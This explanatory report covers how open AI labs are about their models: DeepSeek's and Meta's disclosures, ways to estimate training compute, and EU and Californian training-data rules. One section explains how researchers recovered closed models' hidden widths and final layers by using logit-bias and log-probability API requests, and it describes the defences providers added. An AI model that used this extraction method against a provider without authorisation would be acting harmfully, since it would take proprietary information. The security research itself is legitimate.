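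According to Stanford HAI, IBM was the only company in the 2025 transparency index that gave enough detail for outsiders to replicate its training data, and the only one that let outside parties such as auditors inspect that data. Wan and colleagues report that it was also the only one to release code for training the model.

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) publishes almost everything for its OLMo models, including the training data and logs. A few other groups do the same, including EleutherAI, Hugging Face and a Swiss public consortium that Mozilla describes. All of these groups work on a much smaller scale than the leading labs. Ai2's largest Olmo 3 model has 32 billion parameters, a fiftieth of V4-Pro's total.

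Open data is especially useful when a result looks suspicious. In 2025 researchers found that Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models got better at mathematics even when the training rewarded random answers. Mingqi Wu and colleagues suspected that the models had memorised the test. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) they gave one of the models the first 60% of each question from a standard set. It completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Meta's Llama 3.1, but completed none of the questions published after Qwen2.5 came out. Open weights made this experiment possible, but only Alibaba could search the training data for the questions, whereas anyone can search the training data of an OLMo model.

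### What DeepSeek discloses

DeepSeek's December 2024 report on V3 gave the model's full dimensions (671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active) and the amount of training data, 14.8 trillion tokens. It also gave the training time, 2.788 million GPU hours on Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips that Nvidia made for China. Outsiders can check these figures against one another.

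The best-known number in the report is the cost. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 an hour:

2.788 million GPU-hours × $2 ≈ $5.58 million.

DeepSeek had written that this figure excluded earlier research and experiments, but many readers took it as the cost of developing V3. Such excluded costs can be large. IBM spent roughly $10 million on its Granite model, of which only $2 million went on the final pre-training run and $4 million on data processing. But Writer, the other company that gave its costs to the index, spent most of its money on the final run. There is therefore no standard factor for converting DeepSeek's figure into the full cost.

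*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), which DeepSeek presented at ISCA, a leading computer architecture conference, explains how the hardware shaped the model. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800 GPUs, with eight in each machine and much slower links between machines than within them. Each token uses eight of the 256 experts in a layer, and those eight could sit on eight different machines. To reduce traffic between machines, DeepSeek limited each token to experts on at most four of them. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the company removed this limit for V4 and redesigned how it splits the work among chips. Outsiders can therefore follow this design choice from one model to the next, which they can't do for any choice OpenAI made between GPT-4 and Astra.

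In September 2025 *Nature* published DeepSeek's paper on R1, a reasoning model built on V3. Leading companies' language models had almost never been peer reviewed. DeepSeek put the cost of the extra training at $294,000, on top of the cost of V3, and listed how many practice problems it had used in each subject, including about 26,000 in mathematics. In response to the suspicion that it had copied OpenAI's models, DeepSeek wrote that it had not deliberately trained the base model on their output, but that some of the web pages it collected contained answers they had written. Outsiders can't test this without the training data. Within days of R1's first release in January 2025, Hugging Face had started a project to rebuild the training data and code that DeepSeek had withheld.

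The V4 report gives learning rates, batch sizes, the settings of the optimiser and the lengths of text at each stage of training. From the active parameters and tokens of V4-Pro, the usual rule gives

6 × (49 × 10⁹) × (33 × 10¹²) ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

nearly four times the compute of PaLM. The true figure is somewhat higher, because the rule leaves out the attention operation, which matters more when a model reads very long texts.

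DeepSeek also reported that its model's error sometimes jumped during training, as PaLM's had, and that the jumps came back even after it returned to an earlier saved copy. It traced them to extreme values in the expert layers, which seemed to be made worse by the router, the part that assigns tokens to experts. DeepSeek fixed this by letting the router work from a slightly older copy of the parameters and by clamping certain values between −10 and 10. The first fix made training about 20% slower, so DeepSeek switched it on only after a jump. It said it didn't fully understand why either fix worked and was publishing them so that others could investigate. It credited the clamping to a 2025 OpenAI publication. OpenAI had described the technique in its gpt-oss card, so even that limited disclosure helped a competitor.

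The section on data is far less detailed. DeepSeek says it filtered out mass-produced web pages, collected more text in more languages and favoured long documents such as scientific papers. It doesn't name its sources there or give the share of each type of text. GPT-3's paper had a table of both, though it was vague about books.

### Compressing the attention memory

DeepSeek's most widely copied idea reduces the size of the KV cache. For every token, each attention head computes a key, which later tokens use to judge how relevant that token is, and a value, the information they take from it. The cache holds both, so the model doesn't have to compute them again. V3 has 61 layers with 128 heads each, and keys and values of 128 numbers. If it stored them all, each token would require

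61 × 128 × 2 × 128 ≈ 2 million numbers,

or about 4 megabytes at two bytes per number. A conversation of 100,000 tokens would fill 400 gigabytes, more than the memory of any single chip in the Jalapeño comparisons.

DeepSeek's solution, which it introduced with V2 in May 2024, is called multi-head latent attention. In each layer the model squeezes what it knows about a token into a single list of 512 numbers, c, and stores that instead. Each head has its own learned matrix W for turning c back into a key, and another for the value. The chip doesn't even have to rebuild the keys. To compare a new token's query q with an old key, it needs the product

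q · (Wc) = (Wᵀq) · c,

so it can transform the query once and compare it directly with every stored list. Information about word order would spoil this shortcut, so DeepSeek keeps it in 64 separate numbers. The cache shrinks to

61 × (512 + 64) ≈ 35,000 numbers per token,

or 70 kilobytes, one fifty-seventh of the original size. Other developers had already been saving memory by making groups of heads share keys and values, which is a fairer comparison. The largest Llama 3.1 model does this and still needs 516 kilobytes per token, about seven times as much as V3.

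Moonshot adopted the technique in Kimi K2, released in July 2025, and wrote that it had followed a design similar to V3's. Starting from that design let Moonshot focus on changing it. It raised the number of experts from 256 to 384 and halved the number of attention heads to 64. In Moonshot's tests, using 128 heads instead of 64 reduced the error by only about 1% but increased the arithmetic for a long prompt by 83%. Moonshot published those results too, so other developers don't have to repeat the tests.

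DeepSeek has benefited from Moonshot's openness in turn. It trained most of V4's parameters with Muon, an optimiser that Keller Jordan and colleagues published in 2024. The following year, Moonshot's researchers showed how to use Muon on large models.

V4 compresses the cache in another way, by merging the entries of neighbouring tokens. Some layers merge every four tokens into one entry and use only the most relevant entries. Others merge every 128 tokens and use all the merged entries, which number fewer than 8,000 per layer for a text of a million tokens. All of these layers also keep the latest 128 tokens uncompressed. DeepSeek estimates that V4-Pro needs a tenth of its predecessor's cache for a text that long. Because the weights are public, other groups can also retrain the model. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes how all the V4 models' parameters were trained further on Huawei's Ascend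 chips.

### Why open weights earned so few points

In the 2025 transparency index, DeepSeek scored 32, Meta 31 and Alibaba 26, while IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81. All five release model weights, but doing so directly satisfies only one of the index's 100 indicators.

DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta lost many points on indicators that have little to do with how they built their models. The index has 19 indicators on how much people use a model, what effects it has and how the company monitors it after release. DeepSeek and Alibaba earned none of these, Meta earned three and OpenAI earned seven. A company that gives away its model's weights can't see most of the model's use, though it could still report on its own apps. Ten more indicators cover risks and the measures against them. DeepSeek earned two of these, Meta one and Alibaba none, while OpenAI and Anthropic earned seven each.

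Of the 30 indicators closest to technical disclosure, DeepSeek and Meta each earned points on ten, Alibaba on seven and OpenAI on one. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba each earned only one point for describing their data, which they got by giving its total size. The scoring was strict in places. For example, DeepSeek received no point for the amount of compute, although outsiders could calculate it.

DeepSeek and Alibaba may also have lost points because the researchers wrote the companies' reports for them. The researchers prepared DeepSeek's in May and June 2025, before the *Nature* paper on R1 came out. But Meta wrote its own report (Stanford CRFM, 2025) and scored no better, so a lack of cooperation can't be the main explanation.

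### Meta's changes of course

Meta used to publish more than almost any other large company. In 2022 it released OPT, a model the size of GPT-3, along with the logbook in which its engineers recorded crashes and restarts. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, a paper of about 90 pages published in July 2024, describes a model with 405 billion parameters, trained on 15.6 trillion tokens with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It gives the share of each broad type of training data, but Meta did not name the sources. The paper also reports 419 unexpected interruptions, most of them due to hardware, in 54 days of training on up to 16,000 chips.

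Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 without such a paper, but it still gave the basic design. The Decoder's *Meta releases first multimodal Llama-4 models, leaves EU out in the cold* reports 109 billion parameters for one version and 400 billion for another, with 17 billion active in each. The weaker documentation mattered because Meta later admitted, according to Fortune (2026), that it had raised some benchmark scores with specialised versions it never released. People could see that the ordinary version performed worse because its weights were public.

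A year later Meta stopped releasing the weights of its best model. Muse Spark, announced on 8 April 2026, ran only in Meta's own products at first. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) called it a clean break from Llama, though Zuckerberg said the Muse family would include new open models.

He kept the promise within months. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reports that in August Meta released the weights of a smaller model, Muse Glimmer, and said it would open Muse Spark 1.2 in the next few weeks. The larger release came on 15 October. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) lists 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active. Meta has returned to open weights, but this post, with an estimated reading time of four minutes, is far shorter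 than the Llama 3 paper.

### Who stays open

One explanation is that companies behind the leader gain most from openness. They have less profit to lose by giving up exclusivity, and free weights attract users and outside improvements they would otherwise struggle to get. Model rankings are consistent with this. Mozilla found in September 2026 that the top four models on a widely used index were closed and the next four open. DeepSeek estimated that its V4-Pro trailed the best closed models by three to six months on reasoning tests.

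Comparing models from the same company gives better evidence, because its business and leaders stay the same. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba have each released the weights of weaker models but not those of their best. OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, two days before GPT-5, whose weights it kept private. Google releases the weights of its smaller Gemma models but not those of its best Gemini models. Alibaba released the weights of most Qwen3 models but not those of the largest, Qwen3-Max.

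There is also some evidence that labs behind the frontier benefit from publishing model details. UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia expands lineup* reports that in a week near the start of December 2026, Chinese labs' models produced 73% of the tokens on OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to many models, while American models produced 19%. But those figures don't separate open models from closed ones, and American companies still dominate ordinary consumer use.

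Some companies that trail the leaders have also kept their models closed, so competitive position doesn't fully explain how open a developer is. xAI and Amazon withheld the weights of the models that the index scored in 2025. Mistral also withheld the weights of the model the index scored, Mistral Medium 3, but released those of Mistral Large 3 later that year.

The other explanation is that openness depends on what a company sells or what its leaders believe. Nvidia sells the chips that models run on, so it profits when more people run them. Amazon, which has now released its first open-weight model, rents out computers. An analyst cited by UA.News thinks open models may bring such companies more cloud and hardware business, though she considers the long-term revenue uncertain. IBM sells to businesses, as all three of the highest scorers in the index do. Wan and colleagues attribute most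 of the variation to each company's own choice, because they found wide differences between companies in the same market.

It is harder to test whether developers publish out of conviction. The motive is clear for Ai2, a non-profit that exists to do open research. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that a lead based on secrecy would be temporary and that giving work away earned a company respect. He may well have meant it, but a company trying to catch up would have had good reason to say the same. Meta's disclosure changed while its chief executive and advertising business stayed the same, which suggests that neither business nor belief fully explains what developers publish.

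Competitive position seems to explain best which weights a company releases. Meta's return to releasing open weights fits this explanation. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, judged that without Muse Spark Open and one other new American model, more than 20 Chinese open models would have been better than the best Western one. Competitive position is less useful for predicting whether a company also publishes data and code, as IBM and Ai2 do for their own reasons.

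Moonshot may soon provide a stronger test of whether a company opens its models only because it is behind, since such a company should become more guarded as it catches up. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro even though the model beat Astra on a benchmark of financial research. One benchmark doesn't put Moonshot in the lead. But the licence for the earlier Kimi K3 hints at a more guarded approach, because it requires companies that sell access to the model to make a separate agreement with Moonshot once their revenue passes $20 million. DeepSeek's licence has no such condition.

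## How outsiders estimate what labs do not disclose

Outsiders can test an estimation method on DeepSeek's V3 before applying it to models whose developers disclose less, because DeepSeek published both V3's design and the chip time its training took. Estimates of training compute work well for V3, but the estimate for GPT-4 could be wrong by a factor of 31. Outsiders have also measured the exact width of a few closed networks, though the companies then changed their products to make this harder.

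### Three ways to estimate training compute

Epoch AI keeps a public database of more than 3,200 AI systems. Many developers don't report training compute, and Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes three ways to estimate it. The researchers prefer to count training operations, usually with the formula that gives GPT-3's compute, 6 × active parameters × tokens.

If either number is missing, they can start from the hardware:

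training compute = chips × time × peak rate × utilisation.

OpenAI wrote in 2020, for example, that it had trained an image model called iGPT-L for roughly 2,500 V100-days. Epoch AI assumed 16-bit arithmetic, in which a V100 peaks at 125 trillion operations a second, and 30% utilisation:

2,500 days × 86,400 seconds × (125 × 10¹²) × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

Large training runs usually achieve 30–50% utilisation, so guessing utilisation adds little error to a compute estimate. Guessing how the chips did the arithmetic is riskier. The paper on MedBERT, a medical model, doesn't state the number format or whether training used the chip's fast matrix units, and Epoch AI estimates that this could change the result fourfold.

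The two methods can give different results even for a well-documented model. "Attention Is All You Need" (2017) used the hardware method to estimate that training the larger Transformer took 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Epoch AI counted the operations and got 7.0 × 10¹⁸, less than a third as much. The GPUs probably sustained a much lower rate than the paper assumed.

When outsiders know neither a model's design nor its hardware, they can estimate its training compute from its benchmark scores. Epoch AI takes models with known compute and fits an S-shaped curve to their scores on each benchmark. It then finds the compute at which the curve reaches the closed model's score, and combines the estimates from many benchmarks. This method assumes that the closed model's developer uses compute about as efficiently as the others. A lab that needs only a third of the usual compute to reach a given score will seem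 to have used three times as much as it did. For the leading models of 2024, Epoch AI therefore compared them only with models that were roughly as efficient as Llama 3 or more so.

The estimate also becomes unstable as scores approach 100%. If ten times the compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by seven, a rise in the score from 50% to 51% corresponds to 5% more compute, but a rise from 97% to 98% corresponds to 64% more.

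Epoch AI gives each entry in the database one of three confidence grades. It expects, with 90% probability, that the true value is within a factor of 3 of the recorded value for "Confident" entries, a factor of 10 for "Likely" entries and a factor of 31 for "Speculative" entries.

### A test on DeepSeek-V3

V3 has 37 billion active parameters and read 14.8 trillion tokens, so counting operations gives

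6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The hardware calculation starts from the 2.664 million H800 hours that pre-training took. (DeepSeek's total of 2.788 million includes later stages.) The guide *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* (2026) gives the H100's peak as 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. The same peak should apply to the H800. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, describe it as similar to the H100 except for slower links and weaker 64-bit arithmetic. At that peak, the chips could have done

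(2.664 × 10⁶ hours) × 3,600 seconds × (989 × 10¹²) ≈ 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Dividing the two results gives a utilisation of about 35%. An outsider who knew only the chip hours and assumed a utilisation of 30–50% would have estimated between 2.8 × 10²⁴ and 4.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a range that includes the counted figure.

The rule gives only 222 billion operations per token, but Zhao and colleagues put the figure at about 250 billion, which raises the total to 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the utilisation to 39%. The rule is also within 20% of their figures for three other models. They say utilisation was limited partly because up to 20 of the processing blocks on each H800 were busy moving data between chips during training.

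V3's number format could cause a larger error. DeepSeek did part of the arithmetic in an 8-bit format, which doubles the chip's peak speed. If all the arithmetic had been 8-bit, the ceiling would have been 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the utilisation only 17–20%. An outsider who applied the usual 30–50% utilisation to the higher peak would have estimated as much as 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly three times the counted figure, despite knowing the exact chip hours.

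### Applying the methods to GPT-4

OpenAI has disclosed none of these inputs for GPT-4. The best-known figures come from a leak. SemiAnalysis reported in July 2023 that the model had about 1.8 trillion parameters, some 280 billion of them active, and had read about 13 trillion tokens. It also reported that OpenAI had used about 25,000 A100 chips for 90 to 100 days at 32–36% utilisation. Both methods give the same answer:

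6 × (280 × 10⁹) × (13 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

25,000 chips × 95 days × 86,400 seconds × (312 × 10¹²) × 0.34 ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

All the numbers come from the same report, so their agreement shows only that they are consistent with one another. This is much weaker evidence than it would be for V3. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in March 2024 that OpenAI's latest model had about 1.8 trillion parameters, but he may have been repeating the leak. OpenAI has never confirmed the figure.

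Epoch AI grades its estimate of GPT-4's training compute, 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, as "Speculative" because it rests on second-hand reports of the hardware and training time. A factor of 31 either way gives a range from about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly twice the compute of GPT-3, to about 7 × 10²⁶. The upper end exceeds Epoch AI's estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for xAI's 2025 model Grok 4, which was the largest training run Epoch AI knew of. The range is probably too wide for GPT-4, but a few moderate uncertainties are enough to produce a wide range. The table illustrates this with invented ranges for an outsider who has no leaked information and knows only that the chips were A100s.

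| Input | Low | High | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 10,000 | 30,000 | 3 |
| Length of training | 60 days | 150 days | 2.5 |
| Utilisation | 30% | 50% | 1.7 |
| Training compute | 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 6.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 12.5 |

For Astra, an outsider would have to guess the type of chip and the number format too.

Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a threefold error in a compute estimate equals about eight months of growth, and a 31-fold error equals about two years. The growth rate is more reliable than the estimate for any one model because random errors partly cancel out across many models.

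### Reading a network's width from its answers

In March 2024, two teams showed that customers could send ordinary requests to a closed language model and work out its width, the length of the list of numbers that passes from one layer to the next. Engineers similarly use timing programs to recover undocumented details of a GPU.

In its last step, a typical model turns this list into a raw score for every token in its vocabulary. If the width is d and the vocabulary has v tokens, then

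z = Wx,

where x is the list of d numbers, W is a fixed table with v rows and d columns, and z is the list of v scores. Every possible z is a mixture of the same d columns. With a width of two and a vocabulary of three, for instance, all the scores would lie on a flat plane in three-dimensional space. Real models have vocabularies of around 100,000 tokens and widths of a few thousand, so their scores also fill only a small part of the space available.

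To find the width d, researchers collect the model's lists of scores for more than d different prompts and count how many lists are independent, since after d of them each new list is a combination of earlier ones. Rounding errors make this count unreliable, so researchers put the lists in a matrix and calculate its singular values, which measure how far the data extends in each independent direction, and look for a sudden drop. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues tested this on open models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). They found 2,047 for a model with a width of 2,048, and 757 instead of 768 for the smallest GPT-2, because that model effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

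Commercial services didn't show customers the full list of scores. OpenAI's returned log-probabilities for only the five likeliest tokens, but it also let customers add a bias B to the score of any token they chose. A large bias pushes an unlikely token i into the top five, where the customer can compare it with the token R that was originally the likeliest:

zᵢ − z_R = yᵢ − y_R − B,

where y is the log-probability that the service returns. Each request gives the scores of four new tokens relative to R, and repeating it across the vocabulary gives the whole list.

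With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues measured the widths of several of its models. They found 1,024 for ada, 2,048 for babbage and 1,536 for babbage-002, and OpenAI confirmed all three. For less than $20, they also recovered the entire last layer of ada and babbage, apart from an unknown linear transformation. They measured the width of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo too, and OpenAI confirmed those results but asked the researchers not to publish them.

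In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) guessed that a later version of GPT-3.5 Turbo had a width of 4,096, although their singular values dropped between the 4,600th and 4,650th. They reasoned that developers usually choose powers of two and that faulty outputs could only have raised the count. The first reason is weak, because neither babbage-002's width nor GPT-3's, which is 12,288, is a power of two, and Google later used a width of 4,608, inside the measured range, for one of its open Gemma models.

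An ordinary Transformer has roughly 12 × layers × width² parameters, so knowing its width narrows down its size. With 32 layers and a width of 4,096, it would have about 6.4 billion. Finlayson and colleagues therefore suggested that GPT-3.5 Turbo had about 7 billion active parameters, but warned that a mixture of experts could have many more in total. For example, the mixture-of-experts models DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 both have 61 layers and a width of 7,168, but V3 has 671 billion parameters in total and K2 about a trillion.

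OpenAI and Google both changed their services after Carlini and colleagues warned them about the attack. One defence the team proposed is to refuse requests that combine a bias with log-probabilities, which makes the attack about ten times more expensive. Another is to add random extra dimensions, which the team used to make the smallest GPT-2 look 1,024 wide. Future measurements could therefore give a false width. Finlayson and colleagues argued that companies should leave the access in place, because customers could use it to detect when a provider had quietly changed a model.

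OpenAI's confirmation also supported an older estimate. In 2021 Leo Gao of EleutherAI compared the test scores of OpenAI's commercial models with those in the GPT-3 paper and concluded that ada had about 350 million parameters and babbage 1.3 billion. The GPT-3 paper lists models of those sizes with widths of 1,024 and 2,048, the same values that Carlini and colleagues measured three years later. Gao could make this estimate because OpenAI had published the dimensions and scores of its smaller models, which it has not done for GPT-4 or its successors.

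### Price, speed and knowledge

A model's speed limits how much data the chips can read for each token, as in the calculation for Jalapeño, and its price limits how much chip time the company can spend on each token without losing money. Suppose a company charges $10 for a million tokens and pays $2 an hour for a chip. It breaks even if each chip generates 200,000 tokens an hour, or about 56 a second. Each token takes about two operations per active parameter. On a chip with a peak of 989 trillion operations a second, the model can therefore have at most 89 billion active parameters at 1% utilisation, or 890 billion at 10%. Outsiders rarely know the actual utilisation or how much of the price is profit.

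In December 2024 Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, used the models' prices and speeds to estimate that GPT-4o had about 200 billion parameters and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion. He thought these figures could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has confirmed them.

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tried to avoid guessing about hardware and profit by testing how many obscure facts a model can recall. A model can't deduce the year a little-known museum opened, so it has to store it, and earlier research suggests that each parameter holds only about two to four bits of such knowledge. Li tested 93 open models of known size on 1,400 questions and later dropped 89 questions that were ambiguous or faulty. Each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to the score. For mixture-of-experts models, total parameters predicted the score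 better than active parameters did.

To check the method, Li left out one open model at a time and estimated its size from the others. The typical error was a factor of 1.5, and 86% of the estimates were within a factor of three. But the method estimated 490 billion parameters for Nvidia's Nemotron-70B and 18 billion for Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion. Li's best estimate for GPT-5.5 is 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. The true uncertainty is wider, because only two open models in the sample have more than about a trillion parameters.

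Refusals also distort the results. Li's estimate for Claude Opus fell from 892 billion parameters for version 4.5 to 236 billion for version 4.8. Because the later versions decline to answer far more often, Li doesn't believe the model shrank and treats such figures as lower limits. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) also estimates lower limits, by measuring how accurately a model continues famous texts that almost every developer trains on.

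On the published curve, Li's score of 65.4% for GPT-4o corresponds to about 390 billion parameters, twice Erdil's estimate, and the score of 68.6% for GPT-4 corresponds to about 625 billion, a third of the leaked figure. Li's 90% range is wide enough to include both of the other figures, so the methods are consistent but only weakly support each other.

### Court records, permits and satellite images

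Lawsuits can force a company to reveal facts about its data. In June 2025 a federal judge, ruling in a lawsuit that authors had brought against Anthropic, wrote that the company had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books and had bought and scanned millions of printed ones. These numbers are far more specific than anything in a Claude model card, but they don't show how much of Anthropic's library went into any particular model.

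Outsiders can use permits and photographs to estimate a lab's computing power. xAI applied to the health department in Memphis for a permit to run 15 gas turbines at its Colossus data centre. Aerial images published by the Southern Environmental Law Center in April 2025 showed 35 turbines on the site. The permit that the department granted in July covered 15, with a combined output of 247 megawatts, so an estimate based on the permit alone would have missed more than half of the turbines in the images.

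Epoch AI's *Estimation* page on chip clusters gives a formula that connects electricity to chips:

power = number of chips × rated power × system overhead × facility overhead.

An H100 is rated at 700 watts. Epoch AI multiplies this by 1.82 to account for the rest of the server and, for 2025, by 1.08 for cooling and other losses, which gives about 1.4 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, the turbines in the Memphis permit could power about 180,000 H100s, though the site also drew electricity from the grid.

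Epoch AI tracks data centres through satellite images and permits. It estimates the capacity of the site that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, at about 1.1 gigawatts, with computing power equal to roughly 700,000 H100s. That much power could run about 800,000 actual H100s, but Amazon uses its own chips there. At 40% utilisation, Anthropic could use the site to train a model with at most about 2 × 10²⁷ operations in 90 days, four times the estimate for Grok 4. Satellite images don't show whether the chips are being used to train a new model or to serve customers.

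### What outsiders cannot recover

None of these methods gives a good account of the training data. Researchers can test whether a model has memorised a particular text, as they did with Qwen2.5 and mathematics questions. But a model may have been trained on a text without being able to reproduce it, and no test gives the share of web pages, books or code in the training data.

The training recipe is just as hard to recover. Two developers can train models of the same size with the same compute and get different results because of the order of the data, the learning rate or the rewards used in reinforcement learning. A compute estimate, such as 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would not show these differences.

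A finished model doesn't reveal the failed experiments behind it, although these may account for most of a lab's research spending. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only a minority of this went to the final training runs of the models it released. Outsiders can roughly estimate the cost of the rest, but can't tell what OpenAI learned from it. This is true even of models with open weights. Kimi K2's files show that it has 64 attention heads, but not that Moonshot also tested 128.

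## What laws and outside evaluators bring into the open

Laws now require AI companies to disclose some information that outsiders can't work out themselves, especially about training data. The public still gets little more than broad categories. European Union officials can demand a model's size, architecture and training compute, but must keep the answers confidential. Outside evaluators invited into the labs may see even more, and in autumn 2026 they were still negotiating with the labs over how much they could publish.

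### What each law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. Annex XI lists what the documentation must contain, including the model's architecture, number of parameters, training method, data sources, training compute and energy use. OpenAI left most of these facts out of its GPT-4 report. The Act also entitles companies that build products on a model to learn its architecture and parameter count, though the developer can protect its trade secrets.

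The public gets a summary of the training content, which developers provide on a form that the European Commission issued in July 2025. The Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) explains how officials tried to protect trade secrets. A developer must name large public datasets, but it can describe private ones in general terms unless they are already publicly known. It reports the total amount of data only as one of three very wide bands, and it doesn't have to give the share from each source.

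| Law | Start | What the public gets | What officials get |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties from 2 August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 | Summary of training content | Architecture, parameters, method, data, compute and energy use, on request |
| California AB 2013 | 1 January 2026 | Summary of training datasets | Nothing beyond the public summary |
| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Serious safety incidents, summaries of risks from internal use |
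| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Safety framework | Safety incidents |

Models that were already on sale in the EU before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the summary rule.

AB 2013 applies to generative AI systems, including free ones, that developers have released or substantially changed since the start of 2022. It lists twelve topics developers must disclose, such as the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, and whether the data includes copyrighted material. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the law has no penalties of its own, so the state would probably enforce it under its Unfair Competition Law. AB 2013 has no express exemption for trade secrets.

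SB 53 requires large developers to publish some of what labs had been disclosing voluntarily in system cards. They must explain how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and whether outsiders took part in the assessment. They may remove trade secrets from the published documents if they describe the kind of information removed and why. SB 53 doesn't require them to disclose a model's parameter count or describe its data. But it applies only to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ FLOP, so a company that accepts that the law covers it indirectly discloses a lower limit on its compute. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 also address the safety of frontier models.

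### What OpenAI's summaries tell a reader

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is seven pages long and dated the day before the model's launch. The table lists its main disclosures.

| Question on the EU form | OpenAI's answer for Astra |
|---|---|
| Amount of text | More than 10 trillion tokens |
| Other data | More than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video |
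| Large public datasets | Common Crawl, with no version given |
| Commercially licensed data (yes or no) | "Other", with a paragraph on partnerships |
| Names of the most-used websites | Kinds of site only, such as patent repositories and government resources |
| Period of web crawling | About March 2013 to May 2026 |
| User data | From ChatGPT and Codex, subject to users' privacy settings |
| AI models that generated training data | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6, and unnamed internal and third-party models |

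A reader learns more from this disclosure than from the three paragraphs on data and training in Astra's system card. OpenAI states that Astra is not a fine-tuned version of an earlier model, and that it trained Astra partly on the output of its own older models and of other companies' models. Training on other companies' models is relevant to the dispute over distillation, but OpenAI doesn't name the companies or explain the terms on which it used their models.

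The amounts are much less informative. Astra is in the highest band for text, but so are Llama 3, with 15.6 trillion tokens, and Qwen3, with 36 trillion. Maynard, in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*, found the same problem when he compared xAI's summary with those of other developers. Nor can a reader get far with the usual compute rule. If Astra had 100 billion active parameters, an invented figure, and read 10 trillion tokens once, training would have taken

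6 × (100 × 10⁹) × (10 × 10¹²) = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

This token count is a minimum, and the true number could be many times higher. The minimum is less than the number of tokens DeepSeek used for V4-Pro.

OpenAI says on the form that its crawler began collecting data in March 2013, more than two years before the company existed. It may have acquired older material from somebody else, or the date may refer to the age of the web pages. OpenAI did not explain the date in the form's box for additional comments, where it wrote "N/A".

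The missing website names matter most to people who want to know whether OpenAI used their work. The Commission's form requires developers to list the top 10% of domains by amount of content taken. OpenAI published a similar list in 2019, naming the 1,000 most common domains in GPT-2's training data. Even a developer that fully complied with the EU rule could disclose less about its mix of data than OpenAI volunteered in the GPT-3 paper, because the form doesn't require developers to give each source's share.

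OpenAI's California document, *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*, is vaguer still. It covers all the company's systems in four short paragraphs and a pointer to its system cards. It mentions "trillions of tokens" but names no dataset. OpenAI writes that it began collecting data in about 2018 and first used its datasets in 2021. Since the GPT-3 paper came out in 2020, the second date may refer only to systems that the law covers. Anthropic's document is more structured, but the law firm Goodwin (2026) found that it doesn't identify specific datasets either.

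### How well developers comply with the EU rule

Researchers at Trinity College Dublin's AI Accountability Lab search for the EU summaries and grade them for transparency and for usefulness to people with a legal interest in the information. Their method comes from Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz's *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026). On the lab's web page, *GPAI Training Transparency*, Astra has a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, Claude Opus 5 has a C and a D+, and Gemini 3 Pro has a C+ and a C. DeepSeek-V4 has a D+ for both, even though DeepSeek described the model's design in detail.

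Several small developers did far better. The French company Pleias received two A+ grades, and the Swiss public project Apertus received an A and an A+. Their grades show that filling in the form properly isn't too much work for a small team, but not that OpenAI could do the same without any disadvantage, because these developers have less commercial reason to hide their sources and chose data they could openly describe.

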